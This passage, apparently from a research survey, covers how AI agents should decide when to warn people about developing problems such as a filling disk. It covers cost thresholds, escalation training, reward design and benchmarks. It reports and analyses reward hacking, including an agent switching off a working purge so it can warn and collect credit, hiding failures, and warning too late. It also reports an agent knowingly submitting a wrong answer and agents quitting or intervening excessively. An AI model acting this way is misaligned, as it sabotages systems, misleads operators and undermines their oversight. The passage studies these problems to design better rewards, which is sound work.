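If the disk fills by exactly 0.8 points a day, the agent can wait until day 11 to warn. Suppose instead that the average growth over the coming weeks is uncertain, with a mean of 0.8 points a day and a standard deviation of 0.1. The disk has 33 points left, so a warning on day d comes in time only if growth is no faster than 33/(d + 30) points a day. On day 11, that limit is 0.805, so a warning has a nearly even chance of coming too late.

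The agent might still have reason to wait, because the monthly purge of old logs could end the rise. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the purge still works. Warning today costs about $51 on average, $50 for the review and about $1 for the tiny risk that the warning is already too late. Waiting for the purge means the agent needs the review only if the purge fails, so the average review cost falls to $5. But if it does fail, the warning may come too late, and the company would lose the $4,000 that a timely warning would have saved.

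| Day the purge is due | Fastest growth that leaves enough time (points a day) | Chance that a warning on that day is too late | Expected cost of waiting for the purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 2% | $14 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 8% | $36 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 18% | $77 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 40% | $166 |

The agent should wait if the purge is due within five days and warn today if it is due later. If the growth rate were known to be 0.8, waiting until day 10 would cost only $5. So uncertainty about the growth rate is a reason to warn earlier, even though it makes the forecast look weaker.

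These figures assume that the agent learns nothing about growth while it waits. An agent that checks disk usage every day could warn as soon as growth sped up, so waiting would be less risky than calculated. It could also check whether the purge is still switched on, which takes almost no effort and may be enough to decide whether to raise an alarm.

People take time to act, too. Du Plessis and colleagues subtract the time to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect from the lead time. If the company needs three days to approve an order, warning today costs $59 and waiting for a purge on day 5 costs $104, so the agent should no longer wait.

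Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested alarms whose usefulness shrinks with time, using real records of Dutch loan applications and Italian traffic fines. The records did not include costs, so they tried many combinations. Letting the threshold change as a case progressed reduced costs in most settings. In some, it did worse than a single threshold because the system had fitted the extra thresholds to quirks of past cases. On the traffic fines, the single threshold was sometimes so high that the system never raised an alarm, which cost less than the alarms raised with changing thresholds.

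They also tried waiting until the risk had stayed above the threshold for up to seven events in a row. This made no difference in the great majority of settings, but it sometimes cut costs by 20% or more because it filtered out brief jumps in the forecast. For a disk with one reading a day, waiting for seven high readings in a row would delay the alarm by six days.

### Warnings of different urgency

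An agent may have options between staying silent and interrupting someone. Suppose it can also add a line to a weekly summary, which costs $5 of someone's time and prevents only 40% of failures because people often skim it. The summary is worth using when the risk of failure is above 0.25%. The $50 review prevents twice as many failures but costs $45 more, so it is the better choice only above 2.25%. Without the summary, the agent would request a review above 1.25%.

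The choice should also depend on how much time is left. Sixty days before the disk fills up, a line in the summary may work as well as a phone call, because readers will have several chances to notice it. But the agent has to call if the next summary would arrive too late to act on.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues simulated a choice between two alarms, one of which cost 20% more to act on but did half as much harm when false. A bank, for example, might choose between phoning the customer and blocking the card. A system that chose between the alarms sometimes outperformed the better one used alone, mainly when false alarms were expensive.

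The response to an alarm can matter more than the alarm's quality. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The monitors passed 61 of 75 evaluations of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms was better than never intervening. They beat random alarms raised at the same rate in only five of 15.

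In those tests, an alarm stopped the robot and reset it, which is wasteful if the robot would have succeeded anyway. Replacing the reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than leaving the two stronger robot systems alone. When *RESCUE* chose thresholds by cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data.

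### Who sets the costs

The person who gets interrupted, the company that owns the system and the customers who depend on it would all choose different thresholds for an alarm. In one example, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues worked out costs with UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. An investigation costs staff time, and a missed case costs the benefits wrongly paid. They set the extra cost of a false alarm to zero because UWV is a monopoly and cannot lose customers to a competitor. That may be correct for UWV's budget, but it leaves out the harm to people who are wrongly investigated and lowers the threshold for starting an investigation.

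Du Plessis and colleagues similarly suggest a dashboard that tunes climate warnings to different users, because groups differ in what they gain and lose by acting. An agent could do the same. For example, it could warn the engineer who can fix the disk before it warns the manager, who only needs to know about likely outages.

Often nobody knows the exact costs, but a rough range may be enough. Suppose a review costs between $25 and $100 and a failure between $2,500 and $10,000. The threshold then lies between 0.3% and 5%. A 20% risk is above that whole range and justifies an alarm, while a 0.1% risk is below it and does not. People need to agree on the costs only when the risk falls within the range. Costs can also differ from case to case, as with card payments of different sizes. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, summarises work with B. Zadrozny on estimating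 both the cost and the probability for each case.

The threshold is harder to apply when a failure costs far more than an alarm. If a failure costs $5 million instead of $5,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 80,000. Confirming that a risk is that low would take about 240,000 comparable cases with no failures, so in practice the agent would have to escalate almost everything. A permanent safeguard, such as spare storage or a required review before certain actions, makes more sense than an alarm that is nearly always on.

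### Alarm budgets and minimum recall

An operator who can't quantify the harm of an interruption can limit the number of interruptions instead. *MOBA* (2019) describes this approach for classifiers. The operator caps the share of cases that the classifier may refuse, and no longer needs to specify how harmful a refusal is.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of setting up the problem. The operator can set a penalty for refusing to classify a case, limit the average loss on the cases the classifier keeps, or set the share of cases it must keep. The paper proves that the best strategy has the same form in all three, which is to refuse cases whose expected loss is above a threshold and choose at random among cases exactly on it. A threshold also works when the operator requires a minimum recall, because flagging the riskiest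 cases first catches the most failures per alarm. The choice among these requirements therefore affects how the operator sets the threshold, but the forecasts must still rank the cases correctly.

A limited budget for reviews can also raise the risk at which an alarm is justified. Suppose an agent watches 1,000 databases, and one morning 60 of them have a risk above 1.25%, but the engineers have time for only ten reviews. They should review the ten riskiest. If the tenth has a risk of 4%, reviewing it averts an expected loss of $160. Any further alarm would displace that review, so it is worth raising only if it averts an expected loss of at least $160, even though a review takes only $50 worth of time. If the eleventh database is nearly as risky as the tenth, the company would save money by paying for more reviews.

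If some failures would do more harm than others, the agent should rank cases by how much harm a warning would prevent, not by the probability of failure alone. A 2% chance of failure in the main customer database may deserve a review before a 10% chance of failure in a test server.

Alarms also arrive one at a time, so the agent can't compare this morning's cases with this afternoon's, and it may use up the budget before a worse case appears. It could hold some alarms back, or set the threshold from the number of alarms on past days, but on a bad day the alarms would still exceed the budget. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues assume that every alarm leads to an intervention, and leave staff workload to future research.

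A budget should cap the number of warnings without requiring the agent to use them all. On a quiet day, the ten riskiest databases may all have a risk below 1.25%, and reviewing them would cost more than it saves. On a day when twenty disks are about to fill up, a strict limit of ten would suppress warnings that operators would want, so the agent needs a way to exceed the limit or combine related warnings.

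A minimum recall, by contrast, does not limit the number of alarms. If the operator requires the agent to catch 95% of failures, a weak forecaster may have to flag most of the databases to comply. The operator also needs at least 59 past failures to certify 95% recall with 95% confidence, even if the agent caught every one.

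## Training agents to escalate

An operator can calculate how high a risk must be to justify an alarm, but a language model won't necessarily raise one at that level. Off-the-shelf models escalate at very different levels of risk, and sometimes their behavior changes little when they are told how bad false alarms and missed problems are. Several groups have therefore trained models to escalate better. Most of their experiments deal with a problem that already exists when the agent has to decide, such as a missing instruction, so they cover only part of what an agent needs to warn about a problem that is still developing, such as a disk filling up.

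### The thresholds models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models from four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each case came with a hint about how often a simple rule was right in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

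A model's implicit threshold is the prediction accuracy at which it escalates half the time. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, the best threshold is 75%. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it would usually act on a prediction with an 80% chance of being right. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, so it would usually escalate in the same case. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had fitted thresholds above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was nearly certain to be right. Model size had no consistent effect, because the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model escalated less readily.

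DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then left out the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments.

The next experiment tested whether prompts could move two of the models towards the 75% threshold. The table shows how often the models' choices matched that threshold.

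| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it still acted too often. Even with both changes, Qwen got about one choice in five wrong.

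### Teaching the cost calculation

Fine-tuning worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that used the accuracy in the hint to find the error rate, multiplied it by how many times as bad an error is as an escalation, and compared the result with 1. If the accuracy is 90% and an error is eight times as bad as an escalation, the result is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the model should act. If an error is 20 times as bad, the result is 2 and it should escalate.

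The trained model chose correctly 100% of the time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It also chose correctly every time on film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

Removing the hint lowered accuracy to about 84% on the two datasets tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure it used, usually choosing one between 75% and 85%. A guess of 80% leads the model to act when an error costs twice as much as an escalation, and to escalate when an error costs 20 times as much. Both choices are right for most plausible accuracies. But when an error costs four times as much, the right choice depends on whether the accuracy is really above 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

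The training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. The database agent has to do both, because nobody tells it how likely the disk is to fill. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves an upper limit on the extra loss an agent incurs when it learns to estimate its chance of success from a finite number of labelled runs. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many.

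### Asking about missing information

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents notice that they lack information. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, such as missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictions. One question is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". Agents find most gaps only by working on the task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

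The agent can put questions to a simulated person, played by another language model, who supplies the missing information only if a question targets a real gap. The benchmark's score combines precision P, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall R, the share of gaps the agent asks about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

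The table shows results for the frontier models in the original study. A model counted as solving a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: solved with full information | Database: solved when it had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: solved with full information | Software: solved when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
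| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The GPT models rarely asked. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Some failures came after the agent had noticed the problem. In 8 of 20 database failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented information, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. Agents therefore have to learn to report trouble as well as notice it.

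Newer models do far better on the current leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, where Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be shares of tasks solved. They aren't directly comparable with those in the original study, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks when it had to ask for missing information. But Fable 5.2 scores about as well as Opus 4.6 did when it had all the information from the start. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

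The original study also trained a model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. If q is the chance that a question is relevant, its average reward is

$$0.3q - 0.1(1-q) = 0.4q - 0.1$$

This is positive whenever q is above 25%, so the model gains by asking even if most of its questions are irrelevant. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, each new gap it finds adds 0.25 points, which lowers the break-even value of q to about 15%.

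Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. This is good evidence that asking about missing information is partly a general skill. The tests had only 30 tasks in each field, and every task had missing information, so a model that had learned to ask unnecessary questions about complete instructions would not have lost points.

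### Letting agents quit

Agents may need explicit permission to stop, and often more than permission. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with risky tools and ambiguous instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The study changed only the prompt and did not train the models.

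Agents' average safety score rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3 when they were told they could quit. It rose by 0.40 when they were instead told they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stronger instruction.

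The small loss of helpfulness partly reflects the choice of tasks. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit, so their scores had little room to fall. The study also included no safe, clearly specified tasks on which quitting would have been a mistake, and an agent that abandoned 72% of ordinary maintenance jobs would be useless.

Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping. An agent that expects a disk problem next month also needs the option of warning someone while it continues today's work.

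### Learning from what happened next

To learn about trends, a model needs feedback that arrives after its decision. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as the outcome of an election or a court case. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Another language model then used later sources to determine what had happened. The reward was the log score, ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

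Training reduced the average squared error of the model's probabilities from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The untrained model was barely better than always answering 50%, which would give an error of 0.25. Training also halved the model's calibration error, and the trained model outperformed an untrained model with seven times as many parameters.

Routine records can supply the same kind of feedback. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) uses earlier hospital notes as the input and later notes as the answers, and its trained model slightly outperformed GPT-5. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) predicts whether risks described in company filings later occur, and *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) uses news reports and trade data. A company could train a model on old database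 logs, using later entries to label earlier ones. But all these models answer questions they are given, whereas the database agent must raise problems without being asked.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It trained models to recognise that an agent would run out of budget. The researchers recorded complete runs and replayed them to the model. At every turn, the model saw only the run so far and had to estimate a range for how many more tokens the agent would need, or answer "impossible". The labels came from how each run actually ended.

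Without training, even frontier models were late to detect failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly flagged failure in the last 20% of the run.

Training on worked answers raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a box-pushing puzzle was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the resources still needed was harder, and after further reinforcement learning, only 47% of the model's estimated ranges contained the true value.

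Reinforcement learning without the worked answers failed completely, and the model often answered "impossible" to everything. The reward helps explain why. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, and a range containing the true value earned up to 1.8 points, with more for narrower ranges. Half the training cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned 0.1 points on average. The untrained model's ranges contained the true value only about 10.5% of the time, so always giving a range would have earned less than 0.1 points on average, even if every correct range had earned the full 1.8. The high reward for good ranges was meant to prevent this collapse, but it couldn't work until the model produced them often enough.

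The skill also transferred poorly. Models earned only 17–36% as much reward on a new task as on the one they trained on.

One of the environments, a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space, resembles the filling disk. Untrained models mostly predicted storage use better than a straight-line forecast did, especially early on, but the forecast was often as good for total spending. After training, a small model judged feasibility correctly in 84.6% of cases. Lin and colleagues queried the model at every turn, though, and gave no more reward for an early "impossible" than for a late one.

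Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train their auditor, a model with 7 billion parameters. It first learned to tell prefixes that lead directly into a decisive error from ones that are still safe, then to name the step and agent responsible. This method needs a label for the decisive step, and gradual problems, such as a disk that fills a little every day, don't have one.

### What training on trends would need

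These experiments suggest the following design for training the database agent, though this proposal has not been tested as a whole.

Each episode should continue after the agent has finished its work. For example, a simulator could give the agent two months of history and a routine maintenance job. The agent does the job and may send a warning. The simulator then runs for another 60 days, with nobody stepping in, to show whether the disk fills up. The maintenance job should succeed whether or not the disk later fills up. Otherwise, the agent could learn to recognise failed jobs instead of dangerous trends.

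The labels come from what happens later in the simulation. If new storage takes 30 days to arrive, a day counts as positive when the disk fills between 30 and 60 days later. In the running example, the first 11 days are positive, and after that new storage would arrive too late. The agent must not see anything from after the day of its decision, including file dates or log entries that reveal the outcome.

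Every dangerous trend also needs a harmless match. For example, two databases might be filling at the same rate and differ only in a log entry showing that somebody switched off the monthly purge on one of them. Without such pairs, the agent could earn a high reward by warning about every disk that is filling up. Some pairs should have no visible difference, so that the agent learns to give an intermediate probability when the history doesn't show whether failure is coming. If half the training cases end in failure, the operator must correct the agent's probabilities for the real base rate of failure.

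Finally, the reward must depend on whether the warning is useful. The trigger trained by Baidya and colleagues receives a small penalty for every turn it waits, so it always gains by being earlier. For the disk, a warning 200 days ahead is no better than one 40 days ahead, and people may have forgotten it by the time it matters. With the costs from the previous section, the agent could earn $4,000 for the first warning that comes at least 30 days before a failure, and lose $50 for every warning it sends. Sending a warning then has a positive expected reward whenever the risk is above 1.25%, the threshold the operator would have calculated.

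Researchers already train some agents on timing, though over much shorter periods. *ProActor* (2026) rewards agents for acting at the right point in a conversation, and one weight in its reward controls how strongly training favours timing. *CoPlay* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to advise people as they play video games. AI models and human reviewers marked the periods, typically about six seconds long, when a comment would help. The reward penalised silence during these periods and comments outside them.

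That project ran into a problem that would be worse for rare failures. The training algorithm compares several of the model's responses to the same moment. If the model stays silent in all of them, there is no difference to learn from, so the missed warning teaches it nothing. Pan and colleagues therefore added a separate penalty for silence in such cases.

### Rewards that favour too many warnings or too few

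Every reward implies a chance of trouble above which it is worthwhile to speak up, even if its designers didn't choose that threshold. The table shows the threshold for each reward. The third row assumes that the model's ranges earn 30% of the maximum reward when the task is feasible.

| Reward | Speaking up pays above |
|---|---|
| +0.3 for a relevant question, −0.1 for an irrelevant one | 25% |
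| +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one | 50% |
| 0.2 for a correct "impossible", up to 1.8 for a good range | 73% |
| Costs of the database example | 1.25% |

The second row is close to the reward Zhang and colleagues used, which treats the two kinds of error the same way. The first three rewards would not suit the database agent, because at a 3% risk of failure they would all teach it to stay silent, even though a warning would save the company $70 on average.

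Using the real costs creates the opposite problem if the agent forecasts badly. Suppose 2% of databases are heading for failure and the agent can't tell which. Each one has a 2% risk, which is above the 1.25% threshold for warning, so the agent earns the most reward by warning about all of them. That is the right decision under these costs, but the agent has learned nothing about trends, and the engineers could have scheduled a review of every database without it.

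Comparing an agent's warnings with random ones shows whether it catches problems only because it warns so often. Pan and colleagues counted how many of the important periods their model caught, then subtracted the number a random speaker would catch with the same number of comments. A model that talks constantly catches everything, but so does the random speaker, so the model scores zero. For the database agent, the baseline should be random warnings for the same number of databases. This comparison works better as a test than as the whole reward, because an agent could beat random warnings and still interrupt people far too often.

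### Warnings too vague to be wrong

A warning such as "Storage may need attention at some point" will nearly always turn out to be true. An agent that loses points only for false warnings could learn to write warnings this vague. Lin and colleagues saw a numerical version of this problem when they trained models to give wide ranges. Over 90% of the ranges contained the true value, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. With narrow ranges, the midpoints were typically off by 45%, but only 26% of the ranges contained the true value.

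Their reward is lower for a wider range, which discourages vagueness. A warning in words should be specific too, naming an event, a deadline and a probability, such as "a 30% chance that the database stops accepting writes by 15 March", so that somebody can check it later.

A proper scoring rule then gives the agent the highest average reward for stating the probability it believes. Examples include the log score and the squared-error reward that Hathidara used to train an agent's confidence. But such a rule may still give the agent little incentive to learn. If 1% of databases fail, an agent that always answers 1% gets an average squared-error reward of 0.990, while an agent with perfect foresight would get 1.

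The choice of scoring rule also matters most where failures are rare. Suppose the true risk is 2% and the agent states 0.1%. The agent would fail to give a worthwhile warning, because the threshold for warning is 1.25%. Under the squared-error rule, this error worsens the agent's score by only about 0.0004 points on average. Under the log score, it worsens the score by about 0.04, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to estimate small risks accurately. However, the log score can impose an enormous penalty for a single failure the agent had called nearly impossible. Turtel and colleagues kept probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% to avoid extreme values, but an agent with the same limits couldn't express a risk of 1 in 80,000.

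### Letting trouble happen

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most theory about scoring rules assumes a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. A useful warning breaks this assumption because it is meant to change what happens.

Suppose a disk has a 98% chance of filling if nobody acts, and a warning would cut this to 49%. The agent receives the squared-error reward for its forecast. If it warns someone and honestly forecasts 49%, its average reward is 0.75. If it warns nobody and records a forecast of 98% where nobody will read it, its average reward is 0.98. Both forecasts are honest, but the agent gets a higher reward for staying silent because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

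Rewarding warnings that come true can be even worse. If the agent warns 40 days ahead and somebody adds storage, the log shows no failure, so the warning looks wrong. If it warns five days ahead, nobody can fix the problem in time and the warning looks correct. An agent trained on such logs would learn to warn too late. It could also earn a reward by causing the failure it warned about.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this problem in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A company's internal market on whether a product will launch successfully could reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. Some payment schemes remove this incentive, but with n forecasters they can cost on the order of n times as much. That expense matters less in training, where the reward is a number rather than money.

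*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in the model studied. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines when a forecast will still match the forecaster's beliefs after people have reacted to it. For yes-or-no events, suitable rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to those beliefs as desired, provided the forecast has only limited influence on the event. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. An agent should therefore forecast whether the disk will fill rather than choose between "fills", "somebody adds storage" and "usage falls by itself". Honesty still doesn't remove the temptation in the disk example, where the agent can choose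 between two honest forecasts.

A simple precaution is to train the forecaster only on recorded histories, such as Turtel and colleagues' news questions, where its answers can't change the outcome. The operator can also ask for the chance of failure if nobody acts, which a warning doesn't change. But that forecast can be checked only when nobody acts, and in a well-run company those will mostly be the cases that looked safe.

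The agent's decision to warn needs its own reward, but under the $4,000 credit proposed earlier, an agent could switch off a working purge, warn about the rising disk usage and collect $3,950. Charging the agent $50 for each warning and $5,000 for each failure, with no credit for rescues, would fix this. Breaking the purge and then warning would cost it $1,050 on average, because one warning in five fails to prevent the outage, while leaving the purge alone would cost nothing. An honest warning would still be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeded 1.25%.

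Penalizing the agent for all losses also gives it a reason to hide failures, so the record of failures must come from a system it can't edit. The penalties also make learning noisier, because some are for outages the agent could neither foresee nor prevent. A simulator can reduce this noise by running the same episode many times with and without a warning, but the agent will then learn only about the kinds of trouble the simulator can produce.

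## Tests of whether agents notice upcoming problems unprompted

To find out whether an agent would report a disk that is filling up, a tester has to give it some other job and see whether it mentions the disk unprompted. Existing benchmarks test parts of this ability. Some check whether agents can find a problem that nobody has pointed out, or recognize when to keep quiet. Others put an agent in charge of a running system but either tell it what to look for or begin the test only after something has gone wrong.

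### Problems buried in documents

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a set of 1,000 simulated office cases. In each case, the agent gets about 80 e-mails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an invented employee, roughly 108,000 tokens in all. A few of the documents reveal a "bottleneck", such as a missed deadline or a colleague who never sent a promised file. The agent has to pick out those documents, identify the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that solves it.

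GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 40% on the final action. Answers with most of the critical details get half marks, so these models fully solved at most 40% of the cases. Both models are from 2025, so current models may do better.

Every case contains a bottleneck, so silence is never right. An agent that saw a crisis in every inbox would lose nothing by it.

Much of the difficulty in PROBE lies in finding the evidence. Three people scored an average of 71% at naming the problem after the researchers removed the irrelevant documents and cut the rest to about 1,000 tokens. On the full set, which was too long for people to attempt, the best models scored 43%. If one e-mail promises a report by Friday and another mentions that the report's author is away until Monday, anyone who reads both will see the conflict. With the disk that is filling up, an agent that has collected the readings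 still has to work out how fast usage is rising and whether anything will stop it. PROBE's documents are dated, and some cases depend on their order, but Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that the user's circumstances stay fixed.

### When to speak and when to keep quiet

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which doing nothing can be the right answer. The test, HALO-Arena, has 400 scenarios set in the e-mail, calendars, chats and payment apps of 50 simulated people. Each scenario unfolds over four to six events. At a checkpoint, the agent sees the events so far and can search the person's files and database. It then sends a reminder, prepares something, carries out an action or does nothing.

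The scenarios cover four kinds of need: a possible harm that hasn't happened yet (called "risk"), a missing prerequisite for a later activity, a stalled activity, and an optional benefit. Risk is the closest of these to a filling disk. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and accepted "no action" when there was good reason not to act.

| Model | Acceptable responses | Acceptable, risk scenarios | Took no action | Too early | Too late |
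|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 75.0% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 71.0% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 68.0% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 61.5% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 58.0% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 54.5% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 9.4% |

The two best models did not intervene in nearly a third of their responses. At 623 checkpoints where both Gemini models responded, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. As a result, its accepted interventions were 6 points higher, but its accepted silences were 21 points lower. Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

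These scores would not carry over to a setting where trouble is rare. Qwen3.8-27B intervened in 99.6% of its responses, and annotators accepted 55% of them, so intervening was right at more than half of its checkpoints. If only 2% of databases were heading for failure, a model that intervened this often would be wrong nearly every time. Pei and colleagues caution that their mix of needs doesn't show how often those needs occur in real life.

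HALO-Arena also shows that it helps to check for evidence before giving a reminder. Annotators accepted 59% of reminders from agents that had read something in the files or database, and 41% from agents that hadn't. The gap was about 9 points after allowing for differences between checkpoints and models. But the evidence tends to be a fact that somebody has written down, so the agent doesn't have to infer a trend. Before a trip, for example, it might check which supplies the person needs and whether anyone has authorised a purchase.

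*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests similar judgement on a simulated phone. In 64 of the tasks, the agent gets no instruction, only the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past actions. For example, when the user arrives at the office in the morning, the agent might order coffee, ask first or do nothing. The right choice depends on that user's routine.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84% of the easier tasks and 53% of the harder ones, which left 20 failures. In 12 of these it intervened when it shouldn't have. In four it did nothing when it should have acted, which Chen and colleagues call false passivity. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the opposite tendency, a difference that a single success rate would not show. It stayed silent in 74% of the cases where it should have, the best result of any model shown, but acted in only 32% of the cases that required action.

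KnowU-Bench rewards an agent for recognising that today is like other days, whereas the database agent needs to spot the one rise in disk usage that will continue, after many earlier rises that came back down.

*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can anticipate a user's next question. Its benchmark, ProActEval, has 200 scripted scenarios. For example, a user who has just learned how much their employer adds to their retirement savings will probably ask how to enrol. The agent succeeds if it answers the question before the user asks it.

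Hu and colleagues' agent uses the idle time between messages to predict the user's questions and prepare answers. It anticipated 703 of 1,572 predictable needs, compared with 32 for an earlier system. It also cut the turns needed to cover everything essential from 8.1 to 6.9. Another version, which spent the idle time searching without predicting what the user would need, anticipated none. So extra computing time alone may not make an agent anticipate what the user will need.

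Nothing is going wrong in these conversations. The scoring penalises false statements and unmet needs but doesn't penalise true information that nobody wanted, so an agent trained on it could learn to mention everything that might be relevant.

### Agents that watch running systems

Some benchmarks use systems that keep changing while the agent watches, unlike documents and chats, which change only when somebody writes something. In *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the user tells the agent exactly what to watch for, such as a share price reaching $500. The benchmark has 100 tasks on ten imitation websites. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only by waiting until the end.

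How long an agent keeps waiting for an event depends partly on the software around it. GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks with a tool that checks the page every second and wakes the agent when the condition seems to be met. With a simple sleep timer, it completed 68% and gave up early on 30% of the tasks where nothing happened, sometimes while stating that the event had not occurred. When tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, the success rates were 69% with the tool and 56% with the timer, and the median costs per task were $0.48 and $4.65.

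In some tasks, the agent must wait until a post reaches 100 likes, and in others until it gets 100 more. For the second kind, the agent must remember the starting value, which is the simplest form of noticing change. With the checking tool, GPT-4o succeeded on 50% of the fixed-target tasks and 23% of the tasks that involved tracking change. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the change-tracking tasks. But the user has named the condition, and the agent reacts only once it is met, after a median of 52 seconds.

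*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the example of the filling disk. In 34 monitoring tasks, an agent watches a running program through ordinary system commands and has to say what is wrong with it, if anything. The faults include leaks of memory or disk space and programs that gradually reach their limit on open files. These faults become visible within 5 to 15 minutes, before the program crashes. Some of the programs have no faults.

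The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, was right on about seven of the 34 tasks. Two other combinations of agent and model got none right. Tang and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

| What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Took a single look instead of continuing to watch | 37% |
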